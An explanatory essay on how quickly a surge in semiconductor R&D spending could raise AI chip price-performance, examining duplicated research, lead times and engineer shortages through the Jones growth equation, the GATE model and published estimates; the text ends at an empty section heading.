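# How fast could a surge in chip R&D spending improve price-performance? Duplicated research, lead times and scarce engineers

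## Chip research spending, price-performance and the three limits on speed

Price-performance is the amount of computing a buyer gets for each dollar of hardware. For the processors that train and run AI systems, it is usually measured in FLOP per second per dollar, where a FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. Chip companies raise price-performance through research and development (R&D), by fitting more transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) onto each piece of silicon and by designing circuits that suit the work better. Hardware that handles shorter, less precise numbers also helps. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), the price-performance of GPUs (graphics processors, the main type of AI chip) doubled about every two years, and lower-precision hardware contributed up to another factor of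 ten.

AI has made a sudden jump in chip R&D plausible, because companies that profit from AI could fund it or AI systems could take over part of the research. Here, a spending surge means a sudden multiplication of annual chip R&D by some factor k. Progress would speed up by less than k, because parallel teams duplicate one another's work, new chips take years to reach volume production, and trained engineers are scarce.

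### What chip R&D pays for, and who pays

The fullest breakdown is in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body. The study puts the chip industry's global R&D spending at $92 billion in 2019, or 22% of sales, and divides it as follows.

| Activity | What the money buys | Share of R&D, 2019 |
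|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Circuits for processors, memory and other chips | 53% |
| Pre-competitive research | Basic work on materials and chemical processes, mostly published | 15–20% |
| Wafer fabrication | Process technology: the recipes for printing circuits on silicon wafers | 13% |
| Equipment | Machines that print, etch and test wafers | 9% |
| Design software and reusable circuit blocks | Tools and ready-made parts for designers | 3% |
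| Assembly, packaging and testing | Ways to cut, connect, enclose and check finished chips | 3% |
| Materials | Wafers, gases and specialty chemicals | 1% |

No data exist on pre-competitive research in the chip industry, so Varas and colleagues assumed that its share of R&D matches basic research's share of total R&D in leading countries. They also put design's share at 65% in one sentence, probably because leaving pre-competitive research out of the total raises it from 53% to 65%. The table has no separate line for memory because it sorts spending by activity, and memory makers both design and fabricate chips. Some of the spending doesn't affect computing per dollar, since about a third of the industry's revenue in 2019 came from sensors, power chips and similar parts. A surge in R&D spending on AI processors alone could therefore be large for that field but modest for the industry as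 a whole.

More than half of chip R&D spending goes into designing chips, and only 22%, or about $20 billion in 2019, goes into the process technology and equipment behind new manufacturing methods. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres, as in 3 nm or 2 nm. The number once referred to the size of a transistor's gate, but Varas and colleagues note that it has become an umbrella term for smaller features, new circuit structures and new manufacturing methods together. A chip generation is a new product design, which may use a new node or an existing one, so a company can sell a better chip without waiting for a better manufacturing process. Tape-out is the point at which designers send a finished design to the factory. The remaining steps before sale are manufacturing, testing and, often, corrections.

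Companies pay for most of this research out of their own revenue. NCSES, the US government's statistical agency for science and engineering, found that American semiconductor manufacturers performed $47.4 billion of R&D in 2021 and that 96% of the money came from the company doing the work. Experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products and processes, made up 90% of that R&D. The government's share is larger when universities and national laboratories are counted, but it was still only 13% of US semiconductor R&D in 2018, according to Varas and colleagues. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the CHIPS Act of 2022, the largest recent American subsidy for the industry, set aside $11 billion of its $52 billion for R&D. That is less than a quarter of what the companies spent in 2021 alone.

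The spending is also concentrated. Firms headquartered in the Americas accounted for about 62% of the world's chip R&D spending in 2023, and Intel alone for 16%, according to TechInsights' *Americas' Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024). The 20 largest spenders put nearly $99 billion into R&D in 2024, TechSpot reported. So a surge would probably begin with a few companies that compete with one another and keep most of their results secret, which affects how much work they would repeat.

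### R&D is not factory spending or chip sales

Most of the large sums in news about AI hardware pay for factories and data centres, not R&D. A company that builds a factory (a "fab") buys the capacity to make chips with a process it already has. A cloud company that fills a data centre with GPUs buys the results of research finished years earlier. Doubling either kind of spending does not double research into better chips, although higher sales do give chip companies more money for it.

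Varadarajan and colleagues project about $2.3 trillion of private investment in wafer fabrication over 2024–2032, compared with $720 billion over 2013–2022. SEMI (2026), the association of the electronics manufacturing supply chain, counted $135.1 billion of chip-making equipment sales in 2025. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* gives expected sales of finished chips as $1.5 trillion for 2026. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, found that AI chips made up nearly a third of chip sales in 2025.

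Research also depends on capital spending. Researchers need laboratories and machines, which NCSES counts separately. American chip manufacturers spent $5.0 billion on buildings, equipment and software for R&D in 2021, on top of the $47.4 billion. A new node also needs a plant to produce it, and some fabrication projects take five years or more to come online, so a lack of plants can delay production even after the research succeeds.

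Price-performance depends on the seller's price as well as on the chip. Research can change what a chip does and what it costs to make, but it does not set the seller's margin. If demand exceeds supply, a chip's price can rise even though its technology hasn't changed. Even the price of a well-known chip can be uncertain. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the price of Nvidia's H100 GPU as about $30,000 in one passage and about $40,000 in another, and the chip's price-performance is a third better at the lower price.

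### The law of motion

*GATE* describes a model of how AI could affect the economy (the name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In the model, investment yields more computing, which lets AI do more work, which raises output and pays for further investment. One link in that loop is the effect of research spending on hardware. For it the paper adapts a standard equation from the economics of growth, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

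growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

- **H** is hardware efficiency, the number of operations per year that one dollar of hardware can perform. It differs from FLOP per second per dollar only by the number of seconds in a year. *GATE* starts it at 10^18, roughly the value for an H100.
- **The growth rate of H** is its proportional gain per year. The paper's starting value is 27.5%.
- **I** is annual spending on hardware R&D. The starting value of $100 billion is a ballpark figure that Epoch's modellers built up from Intel's budget and a guess at how quickly spending falls off across about 100 smaller firms.
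- **λ** (lambda), the duplication parameter, governs how much faster progress goes when spending rises. If spending rises k-fold, the growth rate rises by a factor of k^λ.
- **φ** (phi), the fishing-out parameter, governs how much harder each further gain becomes as hardware improves. With the paper's value of 0.0769, hardware that is ten times better improves about 16% more slowly for the same spending. A negative φ would mean that past progress makes the next step easier. Some economists write this exponent under another convention, so a φ from elsewhere needs converting before anyone compares it with this one.
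- **θ** (theta) is a scaling constant. The modellers set it to 0.192 so that the other starting values produce growth of 27.5%.

The effect of λ alone is easy to calculate because θ and H do not change at the moment spending jumps.

| λ | Doubling R&D multiplies the rate of progress by | Growth of 27.5% a year becomes | Ten times the R&D multiplies the rate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 55% | 10 |
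| 0.7 | 1.62 | 45% | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.32 | 36% | 2.5 |
| 0.14 | 1.10 | 30% | 1.4 |

A λ of 1 means no penalty. The bottom row uses the paper's default, 0.14, which changes the answer a great deal. The modellers began with 0.4, an estimate of how research labour affects progress on the chess program Stockfish, to which they say they "anchor weakly". They multiplied it by 0.35, their figure for how far extra money turns into extra research labour, to get 0.14. The appendix gives no derivation for the 0.35. Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones, and that they are not the institute's forecasts. The equation is useful here as a common notation, but its inputs need evidence from elsewhere.

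In *GATE*, growth also slows as H nears a physical limit. The central estimate of that limit is 100,000 times today's level, with a hundredfold uncertainty in either direction. At that estimate, a tenfold improvement in H cuts its growth rate by a fifth. This slowdown matters over decades but has very little effect in the first few years after a surge.

### Three limits on speed

**Duplicated work.** Samsung has been spending heavily on R&D with 2 nm production among its aims, TechSpot reported. The Japanese start-up Rapidus has been setting up its own 2 nm lines with government help, according to Varadarajan and colleagues. If both succeed, the world will have paid twice for much the same increase in transistor density. The second effort insures against the failure of the first and may bring prices down, but it does not advance the technology by a second step. Economists represent this loss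 as a λ below 1, and they have several explanations for it besides outright repetition.

**Lead time** is the calendar time from spending on research to producing chips in volume. Part of it is manufacturing time. A wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, which take 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to Varas and colleagues. An engineer who changes an early step may wait months to see its effect on a complete chip. More money can fund more experiments in parallel, but it does much less to shorten each one, and a new design or node needs many rounds in sequence.

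**Scarce engineers.** Labour made up 66% of R&D costs at American semiconductor manufacturers in 2021, according to NCSES. If every chip company doubled its research budget in the same year, the companies would bid against one another for experienced process engineers and chip designers who already work in the industry, and much of the new money would go to higher pay for the same people. The factor of 0.35 in *GATE* is an attempt to quantify this effect, and it implies that doubling the money brings only about 27% more research labour. The limit would loosen if AI systems could do the work of the missing engineers.

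In the equation, λ reflects both duplicated research and the shortage of engineers, if I stands for money, as it does in *GATE*. If I stood for the number of researchers, λ would be higher and the shortage would need a separate calculation. The equation omits lead time. The growth rate in any year depends on spending in that same year, so doubling budgets in January would make new hardware improve faster in January. The simplest fix is to replace this year's spending with spending from L years earlier, where L is the lead time. This is still crude, because a revised design on an existing node reaches buyers sooner than a new node does.

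All three limits matter most in the first years. If the extra research takes three years to reach the market, it has no effect within a three-year forecast and only seven years to act within a ten-year one. The supply of engineers is nearly fixed at first but can grow as universities and employers train more. Duplication is a less obvious case. The long-run gain depends on the R&D return, λ/φ, which is the percentage gain in price-performance for each 1% of growth in research effort. An industry with λ = 1 and φ = 0.2 has a return of 5, as does one with λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.08, so the same permanent rise in spending would eventually improve price-performance by the same amount in both. But when spending doubles, progress immediately becomes twice as fast in the first industry and only 1.32 times as fast in the second. Data from a long period of steadily growing budgets can therefore give a fairly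 good estimate of the return but little information about the response to a sudden jump.

### The question in exact terms

Suppose annual chip R&D spending rises in year 0 to k times what it would otherwise have been, and stays at that multiple. How much better is price-performance in years 1, 3, 5 and 10 than without the surge?

The answer is the ratio of price-performance with the surge to price-performance in the same year if budgets had followed their old path. A ratio of 1.5 in year 5 means that a buyer that year gets 50% more computing per dollar than without the surge. Comparing with year 0 would overstate the effect, because price-performance improving at 27.5% a year rises more than tenfold in a decade without a surge. At that pace, a ratio of about 1.3 equals one year's head start. The ratio applies only to hardware bought in the year in question, since better chips don't improve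 the ones already in data centres.

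## Why more parallel research gives less than proportional progress

### Where λ comes from

Around 1990, several economists built models in which having more researchers permanently raises the rate of economic growth. Paul Romer's 1990 model is the best known. In the notation used here it has λ = 1 and φ = 0, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) note in *Estimating Idea Production*, so doubling the number of researchers would permanently double the growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction and modified Romer's model to fit that history. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, counted the scientists and engineers doing R&D in five leading economies. Their number grew by 4.8% a year between 1950 and 1993, or about eightfold, while American productivity growth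 stayed flat or slowed a little.

There are two possible reasons why eight times the researchers did not bring faster growth. First, ideas get harder to find, which φ measures. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) compares this to a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. Second, researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, as anglers do when they crowd round a pond, however many fish it holds. λ measures this effect, which *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Jones and Williams, 1999) calls "stepping on toes". Its examples are two researchers who independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, and companies that knowingly race to be first with a more powerful computer chip.

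Jones writes the equation for the number of new ideas rather than the growth rate of ideas, so his φ equals 1 minus the φ used here. For example, a φ of 0.9 in his papers is a φ of 0.1 here.

If λ is 0.4, the last dollar spent buys only 40% as much progress as the average dollar, and a tenfold rise in spending cuts average progress per dollar by three quarters. Jones and Williams assume that each firm takes the productivity of research as given, so it expects twice the results from twice the budget and ignores how its own expansion makes other firms' research less productive. On that assumption, if all the companies expanded together, they would make less progress than they had planned.

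### What λ lumps together

A λ estimated from data reflects anything that makes extra research effort less productive, including the duplicated work that Jones and Williams had in mind. There are at least five such causes, and better coordination would help with only some of them.

The original example of diminishing returns to parallel research is rival teams solving the same problem. Suppose there are 100 equally promising problems, and 100 teams each pick one at random and solve it. On average they solve 63 different problems, because many teams pick the same one. With 200 teams the number rises to 87, a gain of 37% from twice the effort, which corresponds to a λ of 0.45. A coordinator could prevent this accidental overlap by assigning each of the first 100 teams a different problem, but chip companies would have to reveal their plans to one another, and they protect their process technology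 largely through secrecy. Races are harder to prevent, because each company wants the profit from being first. Merging the rivals would end the race, but also the competition that makes them hurry.

Larger teams also spend more of their time coordinating. A team of 10 people has 45 possible pairs who may need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Good organisation helps a lot. For example, a chip factory gives designers rules for what it can print, so they can work without consulting the engineers who develop the process. But some parts of a new process affect one another so strongly that the engineers working on them still have to talk. Making each engineer faster would avoid the extra coordination, because the team would stay the same size, and tests of AI tools can show how much faster engineers can become.

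Extra money also goes to weaker projects, because a company that ranks its research proposals sensibly already funds the best ones. Coordination cannot fix this, since even a perfect coordinator would fund projects in the same order. The effect resembles fishing out, but it happens at a single moment, whereas φ describes what happens as technology improves. New discoveries can create more good projects, so the same money spread over more years would fund better ones.

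The next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average researcher. Economists often divide R&D spending by researchers' wages to estimate how much research it bought, but Erdil and colleagues, citing work by Ekerdt and Wu, warn that this correction may be too small for that reason. A coordinator could soften the loss by putting the strongest people on the most important work, but only training can increase the number of strong researchers.

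Finally, companies cannot quickly get more of some things that research needs. For process research, the main one is time on a pilot line, a small production line where engineers try out new manufacturing steps. Suppose results depend on staff and equipment in proportion to their shares of costs, about two thirds and one third at American chip manufacturers. Ten times the staff on the same equipment would then produce about 4.6 times the results. If each experiment instead needed a fixed amount of line time, and the line was already full, the extra staff would produce almost nothing. Sharing lines between companies would help only if some lines had idle hours. Building more lines solves the problem but takes years.

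λ is unlikely to stay constant after a surge, because some of these losses fade and others don't. The shortages of pilot lines and engineers would gradually ease as new lines are built and more engineers are trained, so the same budget should produce more progress in its fifth year than in its first. Overlap between rivals and the shortage of good projects don't tend to fade. An estimate based on one-year changes in spending would therefore probably understate the effect of a decade-long surge, while an estimate based on changes over decades would overstate the effect in the first year.

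### The best of many attempts

Parallel attempts bring diminishing returns even when nobody wastes effort, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose several teams try different ways to improve the same part of a chip, and the company adopts only the best result. Each team's improvement is a random draw from an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so small improvements are common and larger ones are increasingly rare.

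The expected best of n draws is then the harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The same sum applies to light bulbs that burn out at random, each lasting one year on average. With ten bulbs, the first failure comes after a tenth of a year on average. Nine bulbs remain, so the next failure takes another ninth of a year, and so on until the last bulb, which takes a full year. The longest-lived bulb, which corresponds to the best research result, lasts for the sum of these waits.

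| Independent attempts | Expected best result | Gain from the last tenfold rise in attempts | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.93 times | 0.47 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 1.77 times | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 1.44 times | 0.16 |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore gives 1.77 times the result. Each further tenfold increase adds about 2.3 to a larger total, so the equivalent λ keeps falling. A λ measured on small increases in effort would overestimate the progress from a tenfold surge.

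The result depends on how common very large improvements are. If they follow a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are much more frequent, the best result grows as a fixed power of the number of attempts, and λ stays constant. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones's annotated list of his work, describes a 1997 model by Samuel Kortum that treats ideas as random draws and in which the Pareto distribution is essential. Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) shows that exponential growth doesn't require this assumption. It can also come from thin-tailed distributions, such as the one in the table, if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of possible combinations of existing ideas. That is encouraging for the long run, but in a spending surge, ten times the budget pays for at best roughly ten times as many tests of those combinations.

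The example understates the gain from extra teams because a new chip contains many separate improvements, in its transistors, wiring, memory and packaging, and a company that moves extra teams to a neglected part gets a nearly proportional gain. But the example also treats attempts as independent. Engineers with similar training who read the same papers tend to try similar things, so 100 teams may amount to far fewer than 100 independent attempts.

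### Shortening a single project

λ describes the progress of a whole field. A company that wants one particular chip or process sooner faces a related but separate trade-off between time and cost, which economists have studied since the 1960s. F. M. Scherer, who worked on weapons development, gave three reasons why a faster project costs more in total. The company can pursue several approaches at once and then discard most of them. It can start later steps before earlier ones finish, and redo some of the work when the earlier results turn out differently. Or it can put more engineers on each step, with diminishing returns. Edwin Mansfield later asked firms what particular innovations would have cost on faster and slower schedules, and found that costs generally rose as the schedule got shorter.

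Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool argued in 1989 that a company that spends steadily on research for some period gains more know-how than one that spends twice as much per year for half as long. They called this effect "time compression diseconomies". The law of motion gives the same result. If λ is 0.4, the faster company makes only 66% as much progress with the same total money. To make the same progress in half the time, it would have to spend 5.7 times as much per year, or 2.8 times as much in total.

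Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, went further in 1975 with what programmers call Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people already doing the work have to train the newcomers, so progress falls at first, which is worse than a low λ. Brooks was writing about projects that were already late, and a company that adds engineers at the start of a new chip design should lose much less. But a surge would reach most projects when they are already under way.

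Some steps also have to follow others, however much a company spends. Suppose a new process needs eight rounds of full wafers, and engineers have to see the results of each round before planning the next. At 14 to 20 weeks of manufacturing per round, the eight rounds take about two to three years. Ten times the budget would let the engineers try ten times as many variants in each round, but not run ten times as many rounds in the same period. Companies can shorten a round by giving research wafers priority in the queue for machines, or by testing a short sequence of steps instead of the whole process. Engineers still need complete wafers at the end to check that all the steps work together.

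Suppose, in the calculation with exponential draws, that a company can make 100 attempts and that each round starts from the best result of the previous one. The expected improvement is 5.2 if it makes all 100 attempts at once and 29 if it makes ten rounds of ten, because the gains add up across rounds. (This ignores fishing out, which would reduce the second figure somewhat.) A surge mostly adds attempts within a round, so it is a poor substitute for time in any research that builds on its own results, as manufacturing process research does at almost every step.

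### Why long-run data cannot settle the short run

λ is hard to measure from the history of chip research because that history mostly contains steady growth. When spending grows and hardware improves at constant rates, the two effects in the law of motion must cancel out, with rising spending pushing the rate of improvement up through λ as much as better hardware pulls it down through φ. This happens when the growth rate of H equals λ/φ times the growth rate of I. Dividing the growth rate of H by that of I therefore gives the ratio λ/φ, the R&D return, but not λ or φ separately.

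Jones did this calculation for the whole American economy in his 2002 paper. Productivity grew by 1.46% a year and the number of researchers by 4.83%, which gives a return of 0.30. A λ of 1 with a φ of 3.3 fits this return as well as a λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.83. Jones needed only the ratio of λ to φ to explain past growth.

The return is much higher for chips. *GATE* adopts Tom Davidson's (2023) estimate of about 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, based on GPU data from 2006 to 2022. Dividing *GATE*'s starting λ of 0.4 by 5.2 gives the φ of 0.077. A starting λ of 0.14 would give a φ of 0.027. The table compares the two pairs of λ and φ after a permanent tenfold rise in spending, with no lead time.

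| | λ = 0.4, φ = 0.077 | λ = 0.14, φ = 0.027 |
|---|---|---|
| R&D return (λ/φ) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Rate of progress is at first multiplied by | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Growth of 27.5% a year becomes | 69% | 38% |
| Time until half of the extra speed has gone | More than 15 years | More than 70 years |
| Eventual gain over the path without a surge | About 160,000-fold | About 160,000-fold |

Data on steady growth would fit both columns equally well. The eventual gain doesn't help us choose between them either, because neither industry could reach it. It exceeds the total 100,000-fold improvement that physics allows under *GATE*'s central estimate.

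*GATE* combines the λ of 0.14 from one pair with the φ of 0.077 from the other, apparently because its modellers treat 5.2 as the return to research labour rather than to money. The return to money in the model is then only 1.8, and the eventual gain from a tenfold surge is about 66-fold. Even the long-run estimate therefore depends heavily on whether researchers measure effort in dollars or in people.

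To separate λ from φ, economists need periods when research effort changed suddenly, or at least departed from its trend. Such periods are rare, and the measurements are noisy. Erdil and colleagues propose as a minimum test that the data should rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. They report that the available measures of effort often fail this test. Failing it doesn't show that research is useless, because when effort and progress both rise smoothly, a constant trend fits the data about as well as any theory of what caused the progress.

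### When duplication is useful

Some duplicated research is useful. A second team can insure against failure, bring prices down, and make a result more reliable by repeating it. Using a simple probability model of research, Pankaj Tandon found that uncertainty justifies some duplicated work, because having more teams raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but that competing firms may duplicate more than this justifies.

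Insurance against failure also has diminishing returns. If each team has a 30% chance of solving a problem, two independent teams have a 51% chance and three have 66%, so the second team adds 21 percentage points and the third adds only 15. Backup teams may be well worth paying for when a failure would cost billions. But they don't raise λ, which measures how much progress extra effort brings and already includes the progress made when a backup team succeeds where the first one failed. Duplicating research can therefore be sensible even when λ is low, but that is no reason to expect a faster response.

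Competition can raise price-performance even without technical progress. If a chip sells for four times what it costs to make, a rival with an equally good chip could push the price down by half, and buyers would get twice the computing per dollar. In the AI chip market, where a few sellers can charge well above cost while demand exceeds supply, this could be one of the larger effects of a surge in R&D spending. But the gain happens only once, and buyers must wait for the rival's chip to reach volume production.

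Repeating research is less useful in the chip industry than in fields where researchers publish their results. When a second team confirms a published result, everyone who relies on it benefits. A chip company that secretly repeats a rival's work learns how to do it, but nobody else gains confidence in the result. The rival's failures also stay hidden, so other companies repeat them.

Jones and Williams found that society typically spends too little on research despite the losses from duplication, because inventors capture only part of the value of what they invent. The only exceptions in their model combined extremely heavy duplication with very high interest rates. A surge in chip R&D could therefore be a good use of money even if ten times the spending made progress only 1.4 times as fast.

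## Statistical estimates of duplication and delay

The best-known statistical study of chip research assumes a value for λ, and the fullest survey of methods for estimating λ contains no estimate for computer hardware. Economists have estimated λ for whole economies and for several kinds of software, so a forecast for chips has to rely on those estimates.

### Research effort behind Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Doubling every two years means growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or about 41% from one year to the next. Because the pace had been steady since 1971, they treated it as constant and asked how much research it took to maintain it.

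Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort as the approximate number of graduates that chip R&D budgets could have hired. For each year, they added up the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This measure rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since transistor counts grew no faster at the end than at the beginning, research productivity (growth divided by effort) fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. They kept the 18-fold figure when the paper appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020.

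It was hard to decide which R&D to count. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% in 2010, so much of Intel's later research may have had little to do with Moore's law. Bloom and his co-authors therefore tried several measures, using the chip share of a company's patents to estimate the chip share of its research. The last column below divides 35% by the growth of effort, which gives the R&D return (λ/φ) if growth was steady.

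| R&D counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth of effort per year | Implied R&D return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Chip share of every company's R&D | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory makers at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All R&D of chip companies and the chip share of conglomerates' R&D, with the same half weights | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
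| Chip share of Intel's R&D only | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The Intel row mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The other rows give returns between 4.6 and 7.3, close to Davidson's range of 4.3 to 7.1 for GPUs. This agreement is mildly reassuring because the two calculations use different data, although transistor counts are not the same as price-performance.

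None of this gives a value for λ. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1, partly because less talented researchers earn less, so a measure based on spending already gives them less weight. They also argue that a lower λ would change the size of the fall in research productivity but not its direction. For example, with a λ of 0.5, the 18-fold rise in effort would count as a 4.2-fold rise, which is still large. They add that economists disagree on the value, and that some think λ could exceed 1 because researchers help one another. They repeated their main calculations with a λ of 3/4.

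They also expected λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. They wrote that duplication and a shortage of talent could easily matter if an industry tried to double its research within a year, but would matter less if the increase were gradual. So their λ of 1 was not meant to describe a spending surge.

Their data could not have provided a better value, because steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to φ. A λ of 1 with a φ of 0.19 fits as well as a λ of 0.2 with a φ of 0.04. Setting both to zero also fits, but it implies that transistor counts would have grown by 35% a year regardless of research spending.

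Critics have focused on how the paper measures research effort. Alexey Guzey and co-authors argued in 2021 that its findings, especially for Moore's law, don't hold up under reasonable changes to that measure. The table supports part of this criticism. Every measure shows effort rising at least eightfold, so the claim that Moore's law needed more and more research looks safe. But the size of the increase is much less certain, and the estimated R&D return varies with it.

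### Attempts to measure λ

Erdil and colleagues tested the other half of the criticism, that the measure of effort may have little connection with progress. They used the paper's data on the whole American economy rather than its chip data. The data cover annual productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. Bloom and his co-authors again calculated the number of researchers by dividing spending by graduates' pay. Erdil's team added random shocks to the law of motion and looked for the values of λ and φ that made the observed history most likely.

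The best-fit λ was 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, giving a 95% interval of about −0.3 to 2.9. This interval includes almost every proposed value, as well as impossible negative values, which would mean that more research slows progress. A test of whether λ differs from zero gave a p-value of 0.13, so the data don't rule out that research effort had no effect.

λ and φ are hard to estimate separately because effort and productivity have trended upward together, with a correlation of 0.974. A correlation of ρ between two series multiplies the effective number of observations for separating their effects by about 1 − ρ². Here that factor is 0.05, so 67 years of data are equivalent to about three. The ratio λ/φ is estimated much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056, provided that λ is positive.

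The chess program Stockfish offers a better test because its research effort both rose and fell. Erdil's team measured progress by how much less computing the program needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of tests its developers completed each day. Using 255 observations from 2013 onwards, they estimated λ at 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.55. The p-value for the effect of testing on progress was 0.004.

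This is the best direct measurement of λ in the survey, but there are several reasons for caution in applying it to chips:

- A model in which testing affects progress predicted the last fifth of the data only slightly better than a model in which it doesn't.
- Developers may test more when they have promising ideas. The number of tests would then rise at the same time as progress without being its cause. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that changes effort but has no other influence on progress, and Erdil and colleagues could not find anything suitable.
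- The input is tests, whereas *GATE* uses the resulting 0.4 as the return to human labour. A chess test has more in common with a batch of experimental wafers than with an engineer, so the figure is better evidence about adding experiments than about adding staff.
- A chess developer can test a small change without rebuilding the rest of the program. An engineer who changes one step of a manufacturing process may have to adjust many others.

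Stockfish also shows that dividing growth rates can give a misleading estimate of R&D returns. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%, so dividing one by the other gives a return of 2.4, but the full model gives 0.83. Dividing growth rates works only if effort and progress have settled into steady growth, which takes a very long time when λ is low. Under the law of motion, a departure from steady growth fades at a rate of λ times the growth rate of effort. If chip research effort grows by 6.8% a year, half of the departure is gone after 10 years with a λ of 1, but with a λ of 0.14 this takes 73 years, longer than the whole history of Moore's law.

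The returns of about 5 for chips come from the same kind of division, so they are fairly reliable if λ is close to 1 and doubtful if it is close to 0.14. A very low λ therefore undermines the evidence for a return of 5.2, which matters for any forecast that combines the two.

For four other software fields, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of progress and the number of people who had published papers on the subject. They therefore started with a deliberately vague assumption about λ (median 1, 90% interval 0.08 to 12.7) and used the data to narrow it.

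| Field | Period | λ (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.41 | 0.29–6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning (systems that learn by trial and error) | 2015–2019 | 1.48 | 0.27–6.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once) | 1997–2018 | 2.14 | 0.39–11.3 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.26 | 0.22–5.8 |

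All four medians are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But the intervals are almost as wide as the prior's, and the prior already had a median of 1. These results are weak evidence against values of λ close to zero, and we can learn hardly anything else from them.

### The average of published estimates

In a 2020 meta-analysis, Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves collected published estimates of how the production of new knowledge responds to research resources and analysed why the estimates differ. The average λ was about 0.2, so doubling research effort would make progress only about 15% faster.

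Estimates of λ tended to be higher in studies that measured research resources by labour, accounted for links between countries, or used statistical methods that correct for reverse causality. They tended to be lower in studies of rich countries only. The meta-analysis also found some evidence of publication bias, which means that some results are more likely to be published than others. The average of published results can then differ from the true value even if every study is sound.

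The estimate of 0.2 may be too low. Research effort is hard to measure, and random errors in measuring a cause make its effect look smaller than it is. The methods that correct for reverse causality can also correct for such errors, which may be why they give higher values. A change in patent law can also make companies file more patents without doing more research. For this reason, Erdil and colleagues warn that using patents to measure effort could produce very low estimates of λ.

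On the other hand, the value for chips could be lower than for a whole economy. A country that doubles its research can send the extra people into new fields, where they don't duplicate others' work. The chip industry can do some of this, for example by moving people from transistors to packaging, but most of a surge would go to companies that want the same things at the same time. It's hard to say which consideration is stronger. The average of 0.2 is best read as evidence that low values are common in the literature.

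### How long results take

Econometric studies of the delay between research and results differ mainly in what they count as a result. In a 1986 paper, Bronwyn Hall, Zvi Griliches and Jerry Hausman compared R&D spending with patent applications at American manufacturing companies in the 1970s. They reported that applications rose and fell mostly with spending in the same year, with little sign of a longer delay. At most, this measures the time to invention. Companies apply for patents early in a project to file before rivals do, and much of the spending comes later, when they turn the invention into a product.

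In 1984, Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman measured something closer to time to market. Using earlier data on ordinary industrial projects, many of them modest improvements to existing products, they estimated that research spending took an average of 1.2 to 2.5 years to produce its first revenue. A new chip design on an existing node may be comparable, but a new node is a much larger undertaking.

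University research takes longer to produce commercial results. Mansfield (1991) asked 76 large American companies about products and processes that depended on recent academic work, and found an average of about seven years between the research and the first commercial use. Adams (1990) compared the number of scientific papers with productivity growth in manufacturing industries and found a delay of around 20 years. That figure includes the time a new technology takes to spread through an industry, so it overstates the time to a first product. These delays apply to the 15–20% of chip R&D spending that goes to basic, pre-competitive work. A surge in such research would do almost nothing for price-performance within five years.

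For semiconductors, research effort has grown too steadily to estimate either λ or the delay from the data. If effort grows by 6.8% a year, effort five years ago is always about 29% below today's. Matching this year's progress with the effort of five years ago instead of today's therefore changes only the constant θ, and the fit is equally good with a delay of one year or ten. *GATE* cites a sample of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to get from construction to production. That excludes the research behind each plant's process, which starts earlier. Records of individual nodes and chips are therefore a better source for lead time than econometrics.

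Delay can also distort estimates of λ. Suppose a company doubles its research budget and the results arrive three years later. A study that compares each year's progress with the same year's spending would report a λ close to zero, even if the extra research was fully productive. This may explain some of the low values in the literature. A forecaster who takes a low λ from annual data and then adds a three-year lead time could be counting the same delay twice.

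### Dollars, people and other companies' research

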